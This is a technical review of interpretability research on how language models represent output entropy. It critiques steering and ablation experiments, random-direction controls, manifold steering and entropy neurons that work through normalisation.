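Changing the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one also has the smallest KL divergence to the original. Researchers could therefore find the temperature that gives the same entropy as the steered output and measure how far apart the two distributions are. This is more informative than comparing token rankings alone, because a tiny shift can reorder nearly tied tokens.

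Steering often has side effects. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) added a probe's direction to the vector from which Gemma-3-4B computes its next-token probabilities, aiming to replace verbs such as "maintain" with "maintains". Partway through, a lot of probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to", because adding a vector changes the logit of every token whose vector is not at right angles to it. Their alternative, dual steering, shifts the probability-weighted average of the token vectors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this minimises the change to everything except the target concept, and in the example it moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

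Overlap between directions inside the network causes similar problems. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), Miller, Draye and Schölkopf retrained a small language model around features whose directions they had pushed towards right angles. When they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" in a word problem, the model wrote about "Aquaman" instead but still reached the correct answer, 624. A comparable result for entropy would be a model that becomes less sure of 624 without starting to prefer another number.

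Very strong steering can achieve its target but make the output useless. In Srivastav's experiments, it made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese on all 200 questions of a science test, but none of the outputs contained a valid answer. Too much steering in late layers also reduced token entropy in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language direction. The steered axis was unrelated to confidence, so a change in entropy is not specific evidence for an entropy axis.

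### What counts as a fair control

The usual control is to repeat the intervention along a random direction. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction carries on average about a thousandth of the variance. According to the main table of Agarwal and colleagues, PC1 of the value vectors in Pythia-410M carries 79.6% on mixed prompts, about 800 times as much. Removing PC1 therefore changes the vectors far more than removing a random direction does, and a larger effect from PC1 could reflect only the size of the change.

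Random controls often don't match the variance of what they are compared with. Agarwal and colleagues draw a random vector from a normal distribution and scale it to length 1, which does not match its variance to that of PC1. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, acknowledges that its random subspaces match the removed subspace in number of dimensions but not in variance.

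One remedy is to match the size of the change. If the intervention moves a vector by a distance $|z|$, the control moves it equally far along a random direction $r$ of length 1:

$$h'_{\text{control}} = h + |z|\,r$$

Srivastav used controls matched in this way for steering. In one setting, the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while an equally large random change gave 2.7%. When steering the opposite way, the language direction gave 0.1% and the random change gave 86.6%, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the difference.

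This control is harsh when PC1 dominates. In Pythia-410M, a typical PC1 distance is nearly 30 times as far as a vector normally varies along a random direction. The result for PC1 is convincing if the control doesn't change entropy, but if it does, the reason may be that the activations have become so unnatural.

Matching the variance avoids this problem. If PC1 carries 40% of the variance and the next five components carry 12%, 9%, 8%, 6% and 5%, removing those five removes as much variance as removing PC1. The control then covers five dimensions instead of one, but it stays within the normal range of the activations. This match is impossible for PC1 in Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, because all the other components together carry only 20% of the variance. Researchers could instead use a direction along which the activations vary strongly but which tracks something else, such as prompt length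 or the frequency of the last word, and match the size of the change.

### When an ablation changes nothing

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a model ignores a signal, because the model may have another copy. Suppose two attention heads both write an uncertainty signal, and a later layer uses the larger of the two values. On an uncertain prompt, both values are 3. Ablating either head's signal leaves the other at 3, so the output does not change and neither head seems to matter. Ablating both removes the signal. Copying either head's value of 3 into a confident prompt, where both values are 0.5, would raise the maximum to 3 and reveal that the later layer uses the signal.

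An entropy signal in the last-layer value vectors is especially likely to have a second copy in the residual stream, and ablating the axis in the value vectors leaves that copy intact.

Later layers can also compensate for what an ablation removes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. When they scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew almost in direct proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes partly restored it by adding a vector in the same direction. They caution that complete removal puts a model in a state that does not occur in normal use, so this restoration may have a different cause from the ordinary cancellation.

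Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model can compensate for a lost signal without a backup that switches on after damage. In their models, some components always oppose the main signal, and their opposition weakens as the signal does. If a signal adds 10 to the margin between two answers and an opposing component subtracts 4, removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by 6 instead of 10. If the opposing component subtracted 10, the ablation would not change the margin, even though both components respond strongly.

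Of the 81 later components tested, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose output weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not be typical. But a model could regulate its confidence in a similar way, which would make an entropy signal look less important than it is.

The earlier an ablation is made, the more of the model remains to compensate for it. After the last layer's attention, at most that layer's feed-forward step and the final rescaling can compensate, so a null result there is more likely to reflect a second copy of the signal than compensation by later steps. In earlier layers, both explanations are plausible.

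### Steering off a curved manifold

Steering moves activations in a straight line, but natural activations may lie on a curve. In the five-point bowl used earlier to illustrate PCA, the most confident prompt is at (−2, 1) and a prompt with intermediate entropy is at (0, −1). Moving the confident prompt two units along PC1 puts it at (0, 1), which has the same horizontal position as the intermediate-entropy prompt but is far from any natural activation. The model's response there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary uncertainty.

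Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found this problem in a setting where the correct distribution was known. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In each case, the residual-stream activations lay along a smooth curve.

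The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation and rises by one bit each time the standard deviation doubles. The curve for standard deviation is therefore also an entropy manifold. When a sequence switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. Its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

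Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. They took the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 300 and 700, and added half of it to the activations. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the distribution became much wider. When they instead moved the activations along a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

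The straight-line intervention raised entropy even though its direction was meant to control the mean. A researcher who looked only at entropy could have mistaken that direction for an uncertainty signal. The interventions all targeted the mean, so the experiment does not test whether moving along the curve for standard deviation controls entropy.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path on language tasks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve $s$ through the averages. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are two of these averages and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are their positions along the curve, the two paths are

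$$h_{\text{line}}(k) = (1-k)h_0 + k h_1, \qquad h_{\text{curve}}(k) = s\big((1-k)t_0 + k t_1\big)$$

As $k$ goes from 0 to 1, the curve and the straight line both lead from one answer to the other. Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

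To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's normal output distributions. The distance between an output $p$ and a distribution $q$ on that curve was

$$d(p,q) = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

They measured the distance to the nearest point on the curve and added it up along each path. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The table shows the total distances and how closely a straight line and the path from the reverse search matched the activation curve.

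| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, activation curve | Match, straight line ($R^2$) | Match, reverse search ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, steering along the curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8. The reverse search is good evidence that the curve matters for behaviour, because it started from the outputs. However, it covered only 32 dimensions of the space where the researchers fitted the curve, so it could not find very different solutions elsewhere.

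A comparable experiment for an entropy signal would fit a curve through the average activations of prompts at different entropy levels, then steer along that curve. If entropy changed as predicted along the curve but not along PC1, the model might still use the signal, and PC1 would be a poor description of it.

### Effects the model does not normally produce

An intervention can also change the output through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

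$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so normally only the third carries the signal from input to output. When $x=1$, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their coordinate along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the coordinate for $x=5$ changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for $x=5$, even though the direction does not include the third unit.

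Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go shopping, then John hands something to someone not yet named. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In one feed-forward layer, swapping activations along a single learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping all of the layer's hidden activations increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Most of the effect depended on combining a part of the direction that varied with the prompt and a part that the prompt did not normally activate.

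The reason is clearest for small changes. Let $\Delta = h_B - h_A$ be the difference between two activation vectors, and let $w$ be the gradient of entropy with respect to the activations. Swapping the whole vector changes entropy by $w\cdot\Delta$, while swapping only the coordinate along $a$ changes it by

$$(w\cdot a)(a\cdot\Delta)$$

If $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w=(0,1)$, the prompts differ only in a direction that does not affect entropy, so swapping the whole vector has no effect. Swapping only the component along $a=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of 0.5. The rest of the vector has an effect of −0.5, which normally cancels it.

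Tanyel and Ayvaz show that searching for the most effective direction makes this error likely. They tested a popular search method on six small language models, measuring the preference between two answers instead of entropy. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations, swapping activations along the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation vector. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole-vector swap instead of maximising its own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

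PC1 is less exposed to this error than a learned direction, because PCA does not use the model's outputs. But steering along PC1 can still activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, which are inactive for natural activations but influence behaviour under an intervention. Swapping all of B's value vectors into A is a simple check. If swapping in only B's coordinate changes A's entropy by 1 bit but the full swap leaves it unchanged, the coordinate can control confidence, but the value vectors do not normally transmit the difference between these prompts.

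## What happened when researchers altered entropy representations?

Altering an entropy representation did not change the model's predictions much in either of the two most direct tests. Agarwal and colleagues removed or shifted the entropy axis in the value vectors of Pythia-410M, but their experiment could easily have missed an effect. A later study steered the residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B towards states of higher or lower entropy.

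### Cutting, isolating and shifting the axis in Pythia-410M

Agarwal and colleagues used the prompts with labelled words, such as "happy is positive". They fitted the axis on 200 prompts and tested the interventions on 300. In each layer, the axis was PC1 of the final token's value vectors, written here as a vector $u$ of length 1. They intervened at layer 12 and at layer 23, the last of the model's 24 layers (the count starts at 0). Each intervention changed the value vector $v$ in one of three ways:

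- cutting the axis, $v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u$;
- isolating the axis, $v' = (v\cdot u)\,u$, which discards everything else;
- shifting along the axis, $v' = v \pm \sigma u$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $v\cdot u$.

For comparison, they did the same with a random direction $r$.

Before any intervention, the coordinate $v\cdot u$ correlated with the model's output entropy at 0.27–0.32. Cutting the axis reduced the correlation to nearly zero, while cutting a random direction changed it by only about 0.01. Isolating the axis preserved the correlation or slightly strengthened it, while isolating a random direction nearly eliminated it.

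The effect on calibration was much less clear. Calibration here is how closely the model's entropy matches the Bayesian standard, measured by average error and correlation. Both measures changed only modestly, and removing the entropy axis did not consistently worsen them more than removing a random direction did.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the axis at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in the same forward pass. The correlation between the axis and output entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but calibration changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions in the same five layers slightly improved calibration.

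Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis is "representationally privileged", because only cutting that axis disrupts the ordering by entropy. But they also conclude that it is not a bottleneck, because the model still handles uncertainty without it.

### A correlation that had to disappear

The first conclusion follows from the algebra of the cut and not from anything about the model. Since $u$ has length 1,

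$$v'\cdot u = v\cdot u - (v\cdot u)(u\cdot u) = 0$$

for every prompt. A coordinate that is always zero can't correlate with anything. If $r$ is at right angles to $u$, the other results are just as predictable:

| Intervention | Coordinate on $u$ afterwards | Reported correlation with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut $u$ | Zero for every prompt | Nearly zero |
| Cut $r$ | Unchanged | Changed by about 0.01 |
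| Isolate $u$ | Unchanged | Preserved or slightly stronger |
| Isolate $r$ | Zero for every prompt | Almost completely lost |

According to one description of the method, the random directions were at right angles to the axis. Almost any random direction in 1,024 dimensions would be nearly at right angles to it anyway.

Any direction that correlated somewhat with entropy would produce the same pattern, even one that encoded only prompt length. The single-layer results therefore add no evidence beyond the original correlation of about 0.3.

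The algebra guarantees this result only if the researchers measured the coordinate in the layer they cut, after cutting it. They almost certainly did, because the paper defines the coordinate using value vectors and an axis from the same layer, and the coordinate's correlation would not have collapsed if they had measured it before the cut.

Removing the axis should make the coordinate along it constant, and a constant has no defined correlation, so the small correlations that remained need an explanation. Rounding errors could have caused them. Agarwal and colleagues also computed the axis from standardised value vectors but may have removed it from the original ones, which could leave some correlation. Suppose the axis $u$ is the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second coordinate varies twice as much as the first. Removing the axis leaves vectors of the form $(d, -d)$. After standardisation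 these become $(d, -d/2)$, apart from a constant, and their coordinate on the diagonal again varies with $d$.

The five-layer result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify where the researchers measured the correlation of 0.07. That value is indistinguishable from zero, since with 300 prompts about 95% of chance correlations lie between −0.11 and 0.11. If they measured it in layer 23 after that layer's own cut, it again follows from the algebra. If they measured it just before that cut, the fall from 0.27 would be a real finding, because it would mean that earlier cuts had disrupted the ordering in later layers. A cleaner experiment would cut the axis only at layer 12 and measure the correlation at layer 23.

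### Was the axis a bottleneck?

The calibration result is about the model's output, so it does not follow from the algebra. But it is weak evidence that the model does not use the axis.

The cut could reach the output only by a narrow route. As written in the paper, it applies to the final token's value vectors. In every layer, not just the last, these affect the prediction only through the token's attention to itself, because no later token exists to attend to it. If $\alpha^{(h)}_{TT}$ is that attention weight in head $h$ and $u_h$ is the head's part of the axis, the cut changes the head's output by

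$$\Delta g^{(h)} = -\alpha^{(h)}_{TT}\,(v\cdot u)\,u_h$$

If the attention weight were 0.05, the attention output would move only 5% as far as the value vector. The paper does not report these weights, so it is unclear how much the interventions changed the input to later steps.

The weak correlation also limits how large an effect we should expect. If the correlation of 0.3 were entirely causal, and the coordinate were independent of everything else that affects entropy, removing the coordinate would reduce the variance in output entropy by 9% and the standard deviation by about 5%. A model could therefore use the axis and still show almost no change when researchers remove it.

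Calibration is also a poor way to detect whether a cut has brought the entropies of different prompts closer together. Suppose the Bayesian standard is 0.9 bits for two prompts, and the model's entropies are 1.5 and 1.1 bits. The average error is 0.4 bits. If the cut moves both entropies to 1.3 bits, the average error is still 0.4 bits, even though the difference between the entropies has disappeared. Correlation with the standard can also fail to reveal the effect, because it stays the same if the cut halves every prompt's distance from the average entropy.

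The shift results have a similar problem, because they don't show whether entropy rose or fell. If the correlation of 0.3 was causal, moving every prompt by one standard deviation along the axis should change output entropy by about 0.3 standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues report that a positive shift slightly improved entropy's correlation with the standard, but this correlation would not change if entropy rose equally on all prompts. They also define the axis's sign in two ways, one positively and one negatively correlated with entropy, so it is unclear whether a positive shift should have raised or lowered entropy.

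PC1 may also have been the wrong direction to remove. Suppose two coordinates contain $n+s$ and $n$, where $s$ is an uncertainty signal and $n$ is much larger unrelated variation. PC1 then lies close to the diagonal $(1,1)$ and mostly follows $n$, correlating only weakly with $s$. Removing the component along the diagonal leaves $(s/2, -s/2)$, which preserves the signal and makes it easier to read because the unrelated variation is gone.

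In this example, the best probe measures the difference between the coordinates, along $(1,-1)$, but changing $s$ moves the activations along $(1,0)$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why such directions differ for two classes of activations. The best probe direction is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. This direction generally differs from $\Delta\mu$, so replacing PC1 with a trained probe might not improve the intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested belief states in a hidden Markov model and birth years in Llama-2-7B, and found that probes trained without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, favour directions that fail under intervention.

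Removing one direction from a layer usually leaves the information in place, even if the axis was a good choice. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction found by a probe and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original and new probes were both 100% accurate. The new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, because the same information was available along other directions.

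Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until new probes did no better than chance or the removals reached a limit. The effect of removing more directions was clear in Pythia-160M, a smaller relative of the model that Agarwal and colleagues used. After further training, the model judged whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average. Removing 256 of the 768 dimensions eliminated 71% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for a random set of 256. Results varied widely between training runs, and many of the larger removals were incomplete. Even so, whether the representation appeared unused depended on how much of it Jiang removed.

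A probe can also read information that the model doesn't need. In one of Jiang's runs with a small Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%) without reducing the model's accuracy. Showing that Pythia-410M does not need the entropy information in its value vectors would take a similar result. The five-layer experiment removed only one axis in each layer, and the paper reports no refitted probe, so the claim that the experiment rules out a "multi-axis" bottleneck is unsupported.

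The absence of an effect is more surprising because the random control was unmatched. Cutting PC1 should have caused more disruption than the random cuts even if the axis had nothing to do with uncertainty. The improvement after the random cuts was probably noise, since five random directions carry very little of the variance. If so, changes of under 1% may be too small for the experiment to measure.

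The paper is also inconsistent about what the researchers did. Its abstract and results describe the interventions, but a passage on limitations reads "we do not intervene directly on the geometry to test necessity". That passage lists moving value vectors along the axis as future work, and another section does the same for ablations at several layers, although the paper already reports one. These passages probably survive from earlier drafts. The paper's best-supported conclusion is its most cautious one, that the single-layer interventions showed no clean causal separation between the entropy axis and a random direction.

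### Entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a stronger test by measuring output entropy directly. They grouped the residual-stream activations of Llama-3.1-70B by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, then averaged each group. At layer 21 of 80, the averages formed a curve ordered by entropy.

Such a curve does not mean that single activations fall neatly into order. In a group of 1,000 activations, averaging reduces independent variation by a factor of about 32, so even a weak relationship with entropy can produce a smooth curve. But the averages do give a set of directions to steer along. If $c_b$ is the average for group $b$ and $\bar{c}$ is the overall average, steering towards the group adds a multiple of the difference:

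$$h' = h + f\,(c_b - \bar{c})$$

For entropy, G. and Lindsey used 20 groups covering 0 to 0.93 nats, with $f=1.5$ in layers 4–20. They tested eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. If the directions controlled entropy, steering towards a group with 0.5 nats more entropy would raise the output entropy by about 0.5 nats, a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.011 for chat and 0.035 for web text.

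Across all 20 groups, the output varied by only 0.04 nats for chat and 0.06 nats for web text. A slope of 0.011 over the full range accounts for just 0.01 nats, so most of the variation in chat did not follow the order of the groups.

The researchers also looked for a representation of surprise, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token it has just read. If that probability was $p$, the surprise is $-\ln p$. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6 nats. Entropy is the average surprise expected from the next token under the model's probabilities, so it describes the prediction before that token appears.

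To see how surprise normally affects later uncertainty, they appended different tokens to the same context. They chose tokens at 20 ranks in the model's prediction and recorded the entropy of its next prediction. They repeated this in 20 chat contexts and 50 web passages, and also gave the web passages to the base model, which had no chat training. If $H$ is the entropy before the added token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ the token's surprise, the results approximately followed

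$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The first term depends on how much more surprising the token was than expected. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of about 3 nats, which is 2 more than expected if $H$ is 1 nat. With invented values of $a=0.2$ and $\beta=0$, the next entropy would be 1.4 nats. The measured value of $a$ was similar in all three conditions, but $\beta$ was strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

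A different token also changes the meaning of the text, so this experiment cannot show that an internal surprise signal causes the change in entropy. G. and Lindsey therefore grouped activations by surprise and steered towards each group's average, with $f=0.5$ in layers 0–39. They used ten contexts at each of several levels of baseline entropy. Output entropy fell when they steered towards low surprise and rose when they steered towards high surprise. It changed by roughly as much as the surprise value did, over a range comparable to that of the entropy groups.

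The two-way effect is evidence against simple disruption, but it is less clear what the surprise directions represent. In the early layers, a token's activations can't depend on the model's finished prediction for that token, because that prediction comes from the last layer at the previous position. Some of the surprise directions may therefore reflect which words tend to be surprising, such as rare names, rather than a comparison with the prediction. G. and Lindsey report no random-direction control for the surprise steering, and they leave open how the signal changes output entropy.

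The entropy and surprise steering also used different layers and strengths, which makes the comparison uneven. If each addition persists in the residual stream, the entropy steering added up to 17 × 1.5 ≈ 26 displacements and the surprise steering 40 × 0.5 = 20. This count is crude because the distances differ between layers and signals, but it doesn't suggest that the entropy steering was too weak. The choice of layers is a bigger concern. The shape of the curves for the model's own chat text changes sharply around layer 20, where the entropy steering stopped, so the experiment could have missed a signal that the model uses after that point.

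The entropy directions also came only from text the model wrote itself, where its entropy is usually very low. Half the test contexts were web text, which produces curves in directions almost perpendicular to those from the model's own text. The result is therefore strongest for chat, in early layers and at low entropy.

### How far the two studies agree

| | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
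| Activations | Value vectors | Residual stream |
| Source of the direction | PC1 | Averages of activations grouped by entropy |
| Main intervention | Removing the axis in one or five layers | Steering in layers 4–20 |
| Test set | 300 prompts | 16 contexts |
| Outcome | Match with a Bayesian standard | Output entropy |
| Result | Change of under 1% in the five-layer test | Slopes of 0.011 and 0.035 |

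Both studies found activations that tracked entropy, but altering them had little measured effect. The Llama result is stronger evidence because G. and Lindsey chose directions by entropy instead of total variance, changed the stream that all later layers read, and compared the output with a predicted slope. Another copy of the signal can easily hide the effect of an ablation, but it is less likely to hide the effect of repeated steering across 17 layers.

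Together, the studies suggest that a clear ordering by entropy is not enough to establish that moving activations along it will change the model's confidence. They don't rule out a causal entropy signal in transformers. They also leave the question open for value vectors, because the Llama study did not test them separately and the Pythia study did not report the effect on output entropy.

### Later attempts to steer confidence

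Editing activations along an entropy-based direction changed output entropy in a study of mathematical reasoning. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a nonlinear probe to arrange activations by next-token entropy. The probe ordered 85–90% of pairs correctly on new problems. Whenever entropy exceeded a threshold of 0.8 to 2 nats, the researchers moved the activations in one middle layer towards the probe's low-entropy side.

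They compared this with edits along a fixed direction (the average low-entropy activation minus the average high-entropy activation) and along random directions, matching the typical size of the edits. The table shows how often each edit reduced output entropy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Model and problems | Probe | Probe, reversed | Difference of averages | Random |
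|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 52.9% | 51.2% | 66.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 55.6% | 46.7% | 65.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 49.5% | 79.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 50.7% | 51.3% | 54.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.3% | 28.7% | 97.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 52.1% | 49.4% | 65.6% | 55.8% |

The probe predicted entropy well but usually controlled it little better than a random direction. The difference of averages controlled entropy better than the probe in every case, as we would expect if the direction that best predicts a signal differs from the one along which the signal varies.

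The best evidence here that an entropy direction can affect confidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The fixed direction reduced entropy in 97.6% of edits but changed the most likely token in only 3.2%, so the model usually became more certain of the same token. However, the table shows how often entropy fell but not by how much, and the effect was much weaker elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the fixed direction reduced entropy only slightly more often than random directions did.

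This result may be compatible with the near-zero slopes in Llama-3.1-70B. Zhang and colleagues intervened only where the model was already uncertain, while G. and Lindsey steered between averages with entropies below 0.93 nats. The models, layers and texts also differed. Testing both entropy ranges in the same model could show whether the range explains the different results.

Lower entropy did not make the answers more accurate. Averaged over the six settings, the fixed direction reduced accuracy by 0.22 percentage points. The probe direction, which rarely changed entropy much, raised accuracy by 0.64 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to which token the edit selects when the choice is close, not to greater certainty.

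*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found another case where activations predicted uncertainty but steering failed. A nonlinear probe predicted how certain an agent was about its next action with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for text length alone. Steering towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as an equally large random change. But the steering direction was associated with an action rather than entropy. The researchers also had no direction known to work in that model, so they could not check that their method could change its actions.

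In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built directions from the difference between words that express uncertainty and words that express certainty. Adding these directions made models give hesitant answers even to simple questions. Some hesitant language is expected, because the directions came from the vectors that make such words more likely. The main evidence is examples of generated text, which do not show whether next-token entropy changed predictably.

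Steering worked more predictably in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) identified an internal signal for how far this process had progressed. In layer 29 of LLaDA, shifting the signal towards a later stage made predictions more confident and reduced their entropy, and shifting it towards an earlier stage did the opposite. A second model, Dream, showed similar trends. The signal represents progress rather than entropy, but it affects how uncertain the next prediction should be, as the surprise of the last token does in Llama-3.1-70B.

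## Which internal mechanisms change a model's output confidence?

Steering along an entropy ordering has had mixed results. Researchers who worked backwards from the output have had more success finding components that change a model's confidence. The best understood of these components are neurons in the last feed-forward step, which act after the model has computed all its value vectors.

### From the last vector to probabilities

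After the last layer, the residual stream at the final position is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. LayerNorm, the normalisation step, subtracts their mean $m(x)$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token, converts the result into logits, and a softmax turns those into probabilities:

$$\ell = W_U\,\frac{x-m(x)}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\ell)$$

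The formula leaves out some learned constants. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the same sequence of steps for Qwen2.5 with RMSNorm.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the entropy but not the ranking of the tokens, just as changing the temperature does. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 1.20 bits. Halving the logits to (1, 0.5, 0) gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, with an entropy of 1.47 bits.

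Halving $x$ doesn't halve a model's logits, because normalisation gives every vector the same length. Patrawala and colleagues point out that the length of the residual stream doesn't directly affect attention and feed-forward steps either, since their input is a normalised copy. Length still has a small effect inside the network, because a later layer's addition changes the stream's direction less when the stream is long. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that small changes in direction raised Pythia-410M's loss about seven times as much, on average, as equally large changes in length.

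What a model can change is how the length of $x$ is divided between directions. Suppose $x$ consists of a part $x_{\text{read}}$ that affects the logits and a part $x_{\text{null}}$, at right angles to it, that $W_U$ ignores. With RMSNorm, the logits are

$$\ell = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U\, x_{\text{read}}}{\sqrt{\|x_{\text{read}}\|^2+\|x_{\text{null}}\|^2}}$$

If $x_{\text{read}}$ has length 10 and produces logits of (2, 1, 0) on its own, adding an $x_{\text{null}}$ of length 17.3 doubles the total length to 20. Normalisation then halves the logits to (1, 0.5, 0).

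### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in a feed-forward step computes an activation $n_i$ and adds $n_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector of output weights. Earlier researchers noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. This was odd because training penalises large weights, so weights that do nothing useful should shrink. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that these "entropy neurons" work through normalisation.

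Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly $W_U$ responds to them, and the response fell almost to zero after about the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining dozen or so. A more active entropy neuron therefore lengthens $x$ with little direct effect on the logits, and normalisation then shrinks them.

To test this, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss, the total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The share of the effect that depends on rescaling is

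$$1-\frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects differed substantially for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but not for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Gemma 2B and the Pythia models. These include Pythia-410M, in which Agarwal and colleagues removed the entropy axis.

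The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge against confident errors. Preventing its activation from rising above its average slightly reduced the loss where the model was right, but sharply increased the loss where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

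The same neuron is active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice, so it could predict the second copy from the first. Keeping the neuron's activation low during the second copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in natural text, the largest reduction was 20%, so the artificial setting exaggerates the neuron's usual influence.

### Later tests of entropy neurons

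Removing LayerNorm tests the mechanism more directly. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average and fine-tuned the model to compensate. Lengthening $x$ then no longer shrinks the logits. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating each of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one.

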